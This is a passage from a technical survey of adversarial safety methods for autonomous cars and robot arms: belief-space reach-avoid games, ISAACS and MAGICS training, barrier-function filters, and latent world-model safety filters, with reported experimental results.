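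| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean completion time (s) | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean completion time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 | 16.4% | 4.54 |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 | 3.7% | 5.13 |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 | 0% | 6.26 |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 | 3.3% | 4.81 |

When the hypothesis held, the belief-space car was as safe as the robust car and took about a quarter less time. It was only 0.24 s slower than the most-likely-type car, which failed in one trial out of nine. The contingency car was slower and less safe than the belief-space car. It waits too long while both types are still possible, because its planner assumes it will learn nothing more. Once it has ruled out one type, it takes too much risk because it plans as if that type can't become possible again.

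On its own, a result of zero failures in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The guarantee is a stronger reason to expect no failures, and the trials mainly confirm that the grid was fine enough.

When the hypothesis did not hold, the belief-space car failed in 33 trials and the contingency car in 37, a difference too small to mean much. The belief-space car lost its safety advantage over the simpler method and kept only a small advantage in speed. A designer who expected people to violate the hypothesis in this way could recompute the policy with a threshold of 0.05. The guarantee would then cover them, but the car would have to wait longer before ruling out a type.

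### ISAACS

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error in simulation. In the adversarial version, a robot policy and an opponent policy train against each other. Hu and colleagues adapted one such method, ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which trains three neural networks. Two networks, called actors, choose the actions of the robot and the opponent. The third, the critic, estimates $Q(x,u^e,u^o)$, the margin that the robot can still secure after both have acted in state $x$. In the original ISAACS paper, the opponent is a disturbance that pushes a car off its predicted course, within a fixed limit.

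The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target that it computes one step later:

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g(x')+\gamma\,\min\big\{g(x'),\ Q(x',u^{e\prime},u^{o\prime})\big\}.$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, $u^{e\prime}$ and $u^{o\prime}$ are the actions the two actors would take there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The minimum in the target comes from the Isaacs equation. The target omits that equation's maximum over the robot's actions and minimum over the opponent's because the actors choose those actions. Computing the target requires a simulator that can produce $x'$, but not a formula for the dynamics.

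The discount makes the learning converge. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the undiscounted update is not a contraction, meaning it doesn't necessarily bring two different estimates closer together. Suppose a new critic predicts a value of −100 everywhere, but the car is parked safely with a margin of 5. Without the discount, the target is $\min\{5,-100\}=-100$, so the estimate stays at −100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target is −98.95, and each further update removes another 1% of the remaining error.

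Discounting also makes distant dangers look smaller. If the margin stays at 5 until an unavoidable collision brings it to −1, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted value $k$ steps before the collision is $5-6\times0.99^k$, which is positive 19 or more steps away. If each step lasts 0.1 s, a car 1.9 s from the collision counts as safe. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 allows the collision to be detected up to about 18 s ahead. The discounted value in this form can never be lower than the true one, so $\gamma$ has to be very close to 1 by the end of training.

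Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The program picks a random starting state and an opponent from a collection of saved opponent policies, and simulates an encounter with the current robot policy.
2. It stores every step: the state, both actions, the next state and its failure margin.
3. It draws stored steps at random and adjusts the critic towards the target $y$. It then adjusts the opponent's policy to lower the critic's estimate.
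4. Less often, it adjusts the robot's policy to raise that estimate.
5. At the end of the round it plays the new policies against the saved ones, keeps the best performers on each side, and makes the most successful opponents more likely to appear in the next round.

Updating the robot less often gives the opponent time to find a good reply to the robot's current policy, which matches the Isaacs equation, where the opponent moves second. Without the saved opponents, the robot could learn to beat the latest one and forget how to handle earlier ones. Both actors choose their actions partly at random and earn a small bonus for variety, which keeps them exploring. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

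### Checking ISAACS against the exact answer

The race-car problem is small enough to solve on a grid, so the trained networks can be compared with the grid solution. The half-metre-long car has to stay on a narrow road and avoid five obstacles while the disturbance pushes it. The robot's policy network has about 70,000 parameters and takes up 284 KB.

Hsu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were mostly cautious, with a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. The robot policy was less reliable, failing against the worst disturbance from the grid solution in 10.4% of the states from which the exact policy stays safe. It was still much more robust than policies trained with random disturbances or none, whose performance fell quickly as the disturbance grew. Random disturbances rarely combine in the most harmful way, so training on them seldom covers the worst cases.

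The learned opponent was also imperfect. It missed the failure in 12% of the states from which the trained robot policy fails in the true worst case, so a developer who relied on it for testing would have declared those states safe. In a larger problem there is no grid solution to reveal such mistakes.

These errors also affected safety filters. Hsu and colleagues started the car from 395 states in which the trained safety policy could prevent a failure but the task policy would cause one. A filter that relied on the sign of the critic's value kept the car safe in 94% of runs. A second filter, which simulated the two learned policies forwards before approving each action, raised this to 99%. A third, which checked every disturbance within the limit over the next 50 steps, had no failures.

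### Adding the robot's belief

When training for the belief-space game, Hu and colleagues run the robot's actual learning algorithm at every simulated step. The algorithm takes the latest observation, or the recent history if needed, and produces the next belief. The training program does not depend on how the algorithm works, which is why they could also use the method in a 200-dimensional problem with a neural trajectory predictor.

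Both actors then receive the belief along with the physical state, so the robot can learn to behave differently when it is unsure. The opponent can also learn which beliefs to induce in the robot.

The simulator also enforces the inference hypothesis by replacing any action the opponent's network proposes outside the inferred control bound with one inside it. Suppose the car has ruled out the rider type and the network proposes crossing at −8 m/s. The simulator changes this to −2 m/s, the nearest speed a pedestrian can reach. The attack fails, and the critic learns to assign a low value to a fast charge in that joint state. If the car has not ruled out either type, the simulator leaves the same action unchanged, and it may cause a collision. Over many encounters, the opponent therefore learns to keep the car from ruling out the rider type until it needs the speed. In a later experiment on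 the same problem, Hu found that the trained opponent kept the car's belief close to uniform.

### The test in 18 dimensions

Hu and colleagues trained networks in this way for the full road example, which has seven physical variables, two types of person and nine possible destinations. They ran each policy through 1,000 random scenarios against each of four simulated people. The first used the opponent policy from the belief-space training, and the simulator kept its actions inside the bound. The second used the same policy without this restriction, so it could violate the hypothesis. The third had trained against a robust car, with no access to any belief. The fourth, which they call noisily rational, walked towards a random destination with random variation in its movements.

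The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in failure. The figures in brackets are the additional trials in which the car stayed safe but didn't finish within 10 s.

| Simulated person | Most likely type | Contingency | Robust | Belief-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-space adversary, hypothesis holds | 40.7 (0) | 31.2 (8.3) | 22.3 (62.3) | 5.7 (0.2) |
| Same adversary, free to break the hypothesis | 62.5 (0) | 51.3 (2.3) | 8.1 (76.3) | 36.4 (0) |
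| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2 (0) | 1.5 (0.8) | 7.4 (73.8) | 1.0 (0.5) |
| Noisily rational person | 10.3 (0) | 6.0 (8.5) | 5.2 (49.3) | 0.5 (0.2) |

The belief-space car failed in 5.7% of trials against the adversary it was designed for and finished nearly all the others. This was by far the best result against that adversary, but the switch to neural networks lost the grid version's guarantee that an exact solution never fails from a state inside its reach-avoid set.

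When the same adversary could break the hypothesis, the belief-space car failed in 36.4% of trials, more than four times as often as the robust car. The 36.4% figure is the most important in the table for a designer who can't rule out such behavior. It also implies that violations occurred in at least about 31% of trials, because a trial in which the adversary never leaves the bound should end the same way with or without the restriction. The rate of violations depends on the opponent and on what the simulation lets it do, so the 2.4% counted in Hu's later experiment isn't a general rate.

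The robust car avoided most of these collisions by not getting past the person. It finished only 15.6% of the trials in that row, against 63.6% for the belief-space car. The two had similar failure rates per completed crossing, at about 0.52 and 0.57. But a car that has stopped can wait for help or for the person to leave, so the robust car's lower number of collisions is still an advantage.

The ranking reversed when the simulated people were noisily rational. The belief-space car failed in 0.5% of trials, while the robust car failed in 5.2% and ran out of time in almost half. If most people on the road behave like this, the belief-space car is both safer and far more useful. However, a simulated walker with random variation only roughly approximates a real pedestrian, and Hu and colleagues did not test this 18-dimensional policy around real people.

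### Why a robust policy fails at all

A robust policy guards against every action that any type can take, so it should never fail. The grid version had no failures in 2,000 trials, but the neural version had failures in every row of the table. Mistaken inference can't be the reason, because the neural version ignores the belief.

Approximation error is one likely cause. The race-car comparison shows that a policy trained with ISAACS can lose from about a tenth of the states that are truly safe, and the road example has more than three times as many variables. The first two rows are further evidence of imperfect training. The robust car failed in 22.3% of trials against the restricted adversary but in only 8.1% when the adversary had more freedom. A perfect adversary would never do worse with more actions available. This one had trained under the restriction against a belief-space car, so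 its unrestricted actions were probably poor attacks on a robust car. A better adversary might make either car fail more often than in the second row.

Some trials may also have started in states from which no policy could guarantee success. The scenarios were random and the same for every car, and the robust reach-avoid set is the smallest of the sets compared that cover both types. Hu and colleagues do not say which failures came from starting in such states and which were due to the networks.

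Outside its reach-avoid set, a car may score higher by colliding than by stopping safely. A trajectory's score is the smaller of its target margin and the lowest failure margin along it. Suppose both margins are in metres, and a car can either stop safely 10 m short of the target or reach the target after overlapping with a person by half a metre. Stopping scores −10 and colliding scores −0.5, so the policy chooses the collision. This can't happen from inside the set, because at least one option there scores zero or more. The robust car usually stopped, so this problem can explain only part of its record, but a designer could remove it by having the car switch, whenever the reach-avoid value is negative, to a policy whose only goal is to avoid failures.

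### The biased prior again

The earlier simulation in which the car starts out 92% sure that the person will not cross uses the same 18-dimensional problem and the adversary from the second row of the table. When the person turned back, violating the hypothesis, the learner restored two of the destinations that the belief-space car had dropped, including "not crossing", and the car slowed down in time. The car probably had room to slow down because its policy was trained on encounters in which beliefs shift.

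This run helps show how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how often the car would succeed. The belief-space car stayed safe in 64% of the random trials against the same unrestricted adversary, so a single success is not surprising.

### Why adversarial training can go round in circles

The trials used networks trained with a method that has not been proven to converge. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves one policy against a fixed environment, but in adversarial training each side's improvement changes the problem for the other. For example, a car may learn to pass on the left, and its opponent may then learn to block the left. If the car switches to the right, the opponent learns to block that side instead. This cycle can continue indefinitely without either policy getting better overall.

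A small example shows how learning speeds affect the outcome. Let a single number $a$ describe the robot's policy and another, $b$, the opponent's, with the payoff to the robot

$$J(a,b)=a^2+2ab+\tfrac12 b^2.$$

If the opponent stays at $b=0$, the robot gains by moving $a$ away from zero in either direction. But the opponent's best reply is $b=-2a$, which turns the payoff into $-a^2$. The best the robot can guarantee is therefore zero, at $a=0$. Now let both learn by small gradient steps, with the opponent learning $\tau$ times as fast as the robot:

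$$\dot a=2a+2b,\qquad \dot b=-\tau\,(2a+b).$$

When the robot and its opponent learn at equal speeds ($\tau=1$), the two numbers spiral outwards because the robot keeps exploiting an opponent that hasn't yet adapted. For any $\tau$ above 2, they settle at zero because the opponent punishes each departure from zero quickly enough for the robot to learn that departing doesn't benefit it.

*MAGICS*, by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to neural networks. The robot and opponent take gradient steps in opposite directions on the same objective, and the opponent takes larger steps. ISAACS had already made the robot learn more slowly than the opponent, but MAGICS includes a proof that the two converge if the difference in learning speed is large enough.

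It also changes how the critic learns. An ordinary critic adjusts its parameters $\omega$ as if the two policies would stay the same, although both will respond to its new estimates. Wang and colleagues treat the critic as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and takes the others' replies into account. If $a^*(\omega)$ and $b^*(\omega)$ are the policies that would result from a given critic, its error $L$ changes with $\omega$ as

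$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\frac{da^*}{d\omega}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\frac{db^*}{d\omega}.$$

An ordinary critic uses only the first term. The other two require second derivatives, which raised the computation per step to 10.5 times the usual amount in one implementation. An approximation reduced this to 1.8 times.

### What the convergence proof covers

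Wang and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one to a local equilibrium, where small changes to the robot's policy don't help it once the opponent has replied. The proof requires smooth objectives, random errors that average to zero, step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, and a critic whose steps eventually become much smaller than the actors'. If the opponent is fast enough, false solutions also become unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to move training away from them.

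This convergence result is only local. Training has to start close enough to an equilibrium, and nobody knows in advance how close that is for a given network. The resulting policy may also be much worse than the best one, or have a weakness that training against a local opponent did not expose. Convergence therefore makes training more dependable but does not prove that the robot is safe.

The experiments support MAGICS's change to the critic more clearly than its use of different learning speeds. In one experiment, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while an opponent pushed against it. MAGICS controllers won 67% to 79% of games, depending on the opponent, compared with 53% to 60% for ordinary adversarial training. A version with the faster-learning opponent but the ordinary critic won only 36% to 41%, so the extra speed alone lowered the win rate in this case.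 With a stronger underlying learning algorithm, MAGICS's advantage over ordinary training shrank to between half a percentage point and about five points.

The gains were larger for a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah. Its average reward was between 968 and 1,122 with MAGICS and between 336 and 409 with ordinary training. The gap was again smaller with the stronger learning algorithm, where the average reward was about 1,440–1,560 with MAGICS and 990–1,020 with ordinary training.

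Wang and colleagues also compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a real four-legged robot while a person tugged at it. Both policies had trained in simulation with forces of up to 50 N. With MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the full 25 s despite pulls that peaked above 120 N, but with ISAACS it fell under weaker pulls. A person can't repeat pulls exactly, so this demonstration doesn't measure the size of the difference.

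### Stronger opponents and gentler filters

A trained opponent may be able to counter only the robot's usual actions. This is a problem for a safety filter, which has to judge whatever action the task policy proposes. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) therefore lets the opponent see the robot's action before it responds, and adds a second training stage in which the opponent faces many saved robot policies from separate training runs, so that it learns to counter a much wider range of actions.

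They use this opponent in a filter based on a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

$$\min_{u^o}Q(x,u^e,u^o)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$. With $\beta(r)=0.9r$, for example, each action must preserve at least 90% of the margin that the robot can currently guarantee. An ordinary switching filter requires only that the margin stay non-negative, so it does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function always leaves an action that meets the condition, from every state in the largest safe set. At runtime they replace the minimum with the trained opponent's reply.

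In one simulation, the opponent could push the body of a four-legged robot with 36 state variables in any direction with up to 50 N. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the barrier filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. Oh and colleagues explain that intervening late magnifies the networks' errors. If the value function is slightly too optimistic, a switching filter acts too late for the robot to recover, whereas a filter that starts correcting earlier can tolerate the error. Even after 50 successes, a true failure rate of up to about 6% is plausible, and the opponent was also a trained network, so it may not have found the worst pushes.

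Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, asked whether such a filter interferes with a demanding task. They combined MAGICS training with the barrier filter and kept the filter running while two robots learned to play a touchdown game, in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. As in ISAACS, the robots sometimes trained against saved opponents, which were chosen here to make the matches even.

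The resulting policies won 76.5% of simulated games against eight other methods and stayed safe in 90.0%. Adding the same filter to other policies after training raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points in this game but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a related game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. The policy had never learned to work with the filter, so it kept proposing actions that the filter had to override.

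Wu and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, neither player can be exploited as long as both keep to safe actions. They do not establish what happens when the filter is imperfect, and theirs failed in about one game in ten. A real robot using the filter against a human opponent stayed safe in eight of ten games as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

Rao and colleagues instead train a single policy for both the task and safety. The program updates its estimate of the policy's safety quickly and the policy itself more slowly. They prove convergence for problems with finitely many states, and their neural-network versions had almost no safety violations in tests. None of these three newer methods includes a belief about the opponent's type, so we don't yet know how much the belief-space car's 5.7% failure rate would fall with better training. Better training would probably help less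 with the 36.4% failure rate, since most of those failures came from actions that the game had ruled out.

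## Using a learned trajectory predictor as the robot's learning algorithm

Bayes' rule requires a list of types and a likelihood for each. A designer can supply these for a pedestrian and a Segway rider, but not easily for everything a driver might do at an intersection. Developers of autonomous cars therefore often use trajectory predictors, neural networks that learn from recorded traffic to forecast where other road users will go. Hu and colleagues replaced Bayes' rule in the belief-space game with one of these networks.

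### How a fixed network learns at runtime

The predictor's weights stay fixed while the car drives, but its forecasts change because its input is the recent history of the scene, which each observation updates. Suppose an oncoming car approaches at a steady speed and the predictor gives a left turn a probability of 0.2. If the oncoming car then slows and drifts towards the centre line, the predictor may raise that probability to 0.8. Bayesian updating is similar, since Bayes' rule stays fixed during a drive while the belief it produces changes.

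The network $M$ maps the history $h_t$ at step $t$ to the belief $b_t=M(h_t)$. Hu and colleagues call the change from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ implicit learning dynamics because nobody writes down a rule for it.

With Bayes' rule, every past observation continues to affect the belief, which is how the robot in the road example became more and more certain that a motionless rider was a pedestrian. Hu and colleagues' predictor uses only the last 1.1 s of observations, so older evidence no longer affects its predictions, whether it was useful or misleading.

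### From predicted paths to a control bound

The predictor is Motion Transformer, a 2022 network that Hu and colleagues trained on the whole Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. It uses 1.1 s of history to forecast 64 possible paths, or modes, for the other car over the next 8 s, and it assigns each a probability. These modes replace the types.

The game needs a set of actions for the opponent, so Hu and colleagues convert the paths in three steps:

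1. They merge paths that overlap and mask every mode with a probability below 0.05.
2. For each remaining mode $i$, a simple feedback controller works out the acceleration $a_i$ and steering angle $\delta_i$ that would keep the other car on the predicted path.
3. They let the driver deviate from that action by up to 2 m/s² and 0.1 rad.

The inferred control bound is the union of the resulting boxes:

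$$\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)=\bigcup_{i:\ b(i)\ge 0.05}\big\{(a,\delta):\ |a-a_i|\le 2,\ |\delta-\delta_i|\le 0.1\big\}.$$

Both cars can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and steer up to 0.5 rad either way, so one box covers at most 8% of the possible actions, while the robust policy in this experiment guards against all of them.

The inference hypothesis now requires the driver's actions to stay within the boxes. If every remaining mode predicts gentle braking at 1 m/s², the bound allows braking at up to 3 m/s². A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² because a child has run into the road violates the hypothesis, even if the predictor was right about the driver's route.

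With 64 modes, a threshold of 0.05 exceeds the limit of one divided by the number of types, which is about 0.016. A very uncertain predictor could therefore put every mode below the threshold, leaving none in the bound. Merging overlapping paths makes this less likely. If 20 or fewer paths remain and their probabilities still add up to one, at least one must reach the threshold.

Because the boxes move with the forecast, small deviations can add up. Suppose the predictor always predicts that the driver will repeat the last action, and updates ten times a second. A driver who is going straight can steer by 0.1 rad at the first step. The next box is centred on 0.1 rad, so the driver can steer by 0.2 rad at the second step, and can reach full lock after half a second. Under this predictor, the bound limits how abruptly the opponent can change its steering, but not the steering angle it eventually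 reaches.

### Two hundred dimensions and four networks

The joint state contains $8+64\times3=200$ numbers, with eight for the two cars and three for each of the 64 modes (its acceleration, steering angle and probability). In the road example, the belief consisted only of probabilities because "pedestrian" meant the same thing at every step. A predictor's mode may stand for a left turn now and a different path a second later, so the state must also record what each mode currently predicts. It keeps only the immediate action from each 8 s path, because the game computes later motion by running the predictor again after every simulated step.

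Hu and colleagues trained four networks with a modified version of ISAACS:

- The robot's actor processes each mode separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature across the modes. The order of the modes therefore makes no difference to its action.
- The opponent's actor also receives the robot's current action, as the Isaacs equation requires. It chooses a mode and an action inside that mode's box, so it can't leave the bound.
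- A static critic scores the robot's position relative to the road edges and the target, and ignores the other car.
- An interaction critic estimates how much worse the other car makes the situation under each mode.

The program combines the two critics as

$$Q=Q_{\text{static}}+\ln\!\big(1+e^{\max_i Q_i}\big),$$

where $Q_i$ is the interaction critic's output for mode $i$, and a higher $Q$ is worse for the robot. The second term is always positive, so the other car can only make the robot's position worse than it would be on an empty road. For a car far away, with $Q_i=-5$ for every mode, the term adds less than 0.01.

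Training began on an empty road, with only the robot's actor and the static critic. The second stage added the other car, with random starting states and actions drawn at random from the inferred control bound. Hu and colleagues found that training needed the first stage to be stable. This is probably because an untrained robot drives off the road almost at once, so neither side learns anything about their interaction.

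### What happened at the intersection

In the test, the robot has to cross one intersection from the Waymo dataset without leaving the road or hitting the other car. Hu and colleagues compared the belief-space policy with a robust policy and with a replanning baseline, which feeds the latest forecast into a standard trajectory optimiser at each step.

| Encounter | Belief-space | Robust | Replanning |
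|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary suddenly turns left | Crossed safely | Crossed safely, with sharper swerves | Collided |
| Adversary turns left as the robot enters | Crossed safely | Left the road | Collided |
| Adversary merges | Gave way, then crossed | Left the road | Collided |
| Replayed human driver | Crossed safely | Crossed safely, accelerating much faster | Crossed safely |

In the first encounter, the belief-space car predicted the left turn by 0.3 s and kept its speed down. When the other driver slowed at 1.5 s to block it, the car had enough room to pass. In the second encounter, it acted early despite a forecast that the other driver would yield.

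The replanning baseline failed all the added tests against the adversary. Hu and colleagues say this is because it couldn't account for how the adversary would change future predictions. A close-up of one run supports their explanation. The adversary deviated slightly from its predicted action to shift the forecasts until it could intercept the robot, much as in the steering illustration above. An accurate predictor doesn't prevent this, because each forecast can be reasonable given the history the adversary has created.

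These runs show that the method can work with a large neural predictor, but they are weak evidence of how safe it is. They are illustrative, cover one intersection and use hand-written target and failure sets, and Hu and colleagues report no failure rates for them. The replanning baseline neither anticipates new forecasts nor plans for a worst-case driver, and either omission could have caused its collisions. The experiment didn't include a contingency policy trained in the same way, which would have separated these two explanations. Every policy handled the replayed driver, but that driver followed a recording and couldn't react to the robot. In the 2026 paper, Hu names neural motion predictors as a possible learner but tests only Bayes' rule.

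Hu and colleagues also showed encounters with two other vehicles. At each step, they treated the nearest vehicle as the adversary and had the other follow its most likely forecast. This pairwise approach keeps the game at 200 dimensions but loses some of the protection. If the robot can avoid one car only by braking and another only by accelerating, each pairwise analysis finds a safe action, but no action is safe against both. The value can also drop suddenly when a different car becomes the nearest, because the earlier analysis didn't account for it.

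### The history that the joint state leaves out

The Isaacs equation assumes that the present joint state, the players' next actions and any noise determine the next joint state. Bayes' rule meets this condition, but Motion Transformer doesn't, because its next forecast depends on the last 1.1 s of motion and the 200 numbers describe only the present. Two oncoming cars can have the same position, speed and current forecast even if one has been braking and the other accelerating. After the same next action, the network may give them different forecasts and therefore different control bounds.

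The equation then holds only approximately, and the error can make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose that three quarters of the training histories leading to a certain joint state allow the robot to secure a margin of 3, and the rest lead to a margin of −1. The critic's input doesn't show which history occurred, so the critic learns the average, 2. A worst-case analysis would have to return −1. More training doesn't correct this, because the input still lacks that information.

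The remedy is to put the history into the state. At ten observations a second, 1.1 s is 11 frames, and with eight numbers per frame the two cars' history takes 88 numbers. Its dynamics are simple, since each step drops the oldest frame and adds a new one:

$$h_{t+1}=(x_{t-9},\dots,x_t,x_{t+1}),\qquad b_{t+1}=M(h_{t+1}).$$

The Isaacs equation is exact again for this state if the predictor's other inputs, such as the map, stay fixed. The belief becomes redundant because the network can recompute it from the history, so an exact state for two cars would need fewer numbers than the 200 in the experiment. But the actors and critics would then have to learn how the predictor maps those frames to forecasts, so a designer would probably keep the forecasts as inputs too, for a total of 280 numbers.

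Traffic makes this harder because the predictor takes the whole scene as input. Each additional vehicle that affects the forecast adds another 44 numbers to the state and requires assumptions about how that vehicle will move. If the sensors are noisy, the state must hold the measured history as well as the true positions. Hu and colleagues avoid these problems by running the training on a learner with memory and accepting the approximation, but they don't measure the resulting error.

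### Letting a network build the state

Another option is to have a network compress the history into a latent state. A world model is a network that does this from camera images and predicts how the latent state will change after each robot action. If the latent state keeps everything relevant from the past, it serves the same purpose as the physical state and the belief together, and a designer doesn't have to specify either.

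Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this idea for failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as a robot arm spilling an open bag of sweets. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a failure margin $g(m)$ for each latent state $m$. The safety equation is then

$$V(m)=\min\Big\{g(m),\ \max_{u^e}\ \mathbb E\big[V(m')\big]\Big\},$$

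where $m'$ is the next latent state according to the world model. Reinforcement learning solves it approximately inside the model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets in order to learn. The result is a latent safety filter.

The equation has no opponent and averages over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, its average value is 0.8, so the filter allows it.

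Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, with a latent state of 544 numbers. They used a grid solution to find 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and a policy trained on the true physical state did so in 246. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

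For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used a different world model, which encodes each camera image as about 98,000 numbers and keeps the past three frames, or 0.2 s. Its training data included 150 recordings of spills. They ran a deliberately poor task policy 15 times with the filter and 15 times without. Sweets spilled in 11 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The same filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours but not on bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. They suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar, but the model wrongly predicted how they would move.

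### Unfamiliar situations

In an unfamiliar situation, a world model may predict a safe outcome because its training data never included the dangerous one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training images never showed the car entering a forbidden region. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter built on that model would have let the car enter the region.

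Their method treats unfamiliarity itself as a failure. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and they tend to agree on transitions that resemble the training data and disagree on others. The method measures their disagreement $d$ so as to exclude ordinary randomness, which every network predicts alike. It then adds $d$ to the state and changes the margin to

$$\tilde g(m,d)=\min\big\{g(m),\ \kappa(\epsilon-d)\big\}.$$

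The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if $d$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. Seo and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. Because $d$ is part of the state, the filter can steer the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar states.

Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode the task policy in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and the share of unfinished trials rose from 1% to 8%. They also ran the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, fewer ended in failure with the new filter than with the ordinary one.

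The quantity $d$ measures whether the model itself is reliable, which is different from uncertainty about a person's type. A robot that assigns probability 0.5 each to "pedestrian" and "rider" may have an excellent model of both. The robot lowers $d$ by returning to situations it knows. This works when the robot's own action caused the unfamiliar situation. If a person behaves strangely, the robot may have no action that makes the scene familiar again, and Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

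### Putting an opponent back into the latent state

An ordinary latent filter can also be too optimistic in familiar situations, because it averages over good and bad outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, bring back the worst case. Their opponent is a latent disturbance that changes the world model's prediction of the next latent state:

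$$V(m)=\min\Big\{g(m),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(m,u^e)}\ \mathbb E_{m'\sim P}\big[V(m')\big]\Big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal P(m,u^e)$ plays the role of the inferred control bound. It contains the probability distributions $P$ that are close enough to the model's prediction and rarely produce latent states unlike those in the training data. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The world model minimises the same divergence in training. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets both limits.

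The second condition matters because a latent state also contains the robot's memory. In the belief-space game, an opponent can change the robot's belief only by taking an action the robot observes. A latent disturbance changes the next state directly, so without a restriction it could produce combinations of scene and memory that no real event would cause.

Seo and Bajcsy trained the disturbance against the robot's policy, much as ISAACS trains its opponent. They compared the resulting safe sets with exact grid solutions for a small simulated car. In one version a hidden fault randomly reversed the steering, and in the other a hidden force pushed the car sideways or along its path. The table gives the percentage of safe states each method wrongly rejected, then the percentage of unsafe states it wrongly accepted.

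| Set of allowed disturbances | Reversed steering | Hidden push |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary latent filter) | 0.6 / 13.0 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Calibrated set | 3.7 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 6.6 |
| Half the calibrated divergence | 1.1 / 13.6 | 0.1 / 27.1 |
| Twice the calibrated divergence | 12.6 / 2.2 | 73.3 / 0.7 |
| No restriction to familiar states | 38.1 / 0.1 | 75.9 / 0.0 |

In the second version, the ordinary filter accepted a third of the unsafe states, while the calibrated set kept both kinds of error, accepting unsafe states and rejecting safe ones, below 7%. The method is sensitive to the size of the set, since doubling the permitted divergence made it reject almost three quarters of the safe states.

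In a harder simulation, an arm tilted one block to slide another onto a third, with the sliding block's friction, mass and bounciness hidden from the robot. With one task policy, the new filter cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%, while an ordinary latent filter didn't change the failure rate. In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 physical settings. The new filter cut failures from 47% to 11%, but successes barely changed, from 33% to 34%, because most of the runs it saved from failure didn't finish.

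A real robot arm served a fried egg from a spatula with tape on it. The tape changed the friction, and the robot received no information about this change. The failure rate fell from 44% to 13% across 50 replayed recordings, each run on three surfaces. In a separate test, the robot used the pessimistic predictions to choose among eight candidate actions, and its success rate over 20 trials rose from 35% to 70%.

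### What a robot loses without named types

The latent methods can handle hidden facts that nobody would think to list, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. But a latent state may leave out something important, whereas a designer who names a type can be sure the robot's belief includes it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes this as the difference between known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

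In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm must tilt an opaque bottle without spilling, and the bottle is either empty or full of rice. The hidden contents would make a natural pair of types, "full" and "empty". With an even prior, a belief-space analysis would guard against the bottle being full until the robot had evidence that it was empty. Kim and colleagues' camera-only world model could detect a spill once it had happened but couldn't predict it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

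Making the filter more cautious could reduce the danger. After conformal calibration on the recorded spills, the camera-only version and the version with touch both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed just 18% of pours, compared with 60% for the version with touch. Calibration corrected the overconfidence but gave the robot no information about whether the bottle was full or empty.

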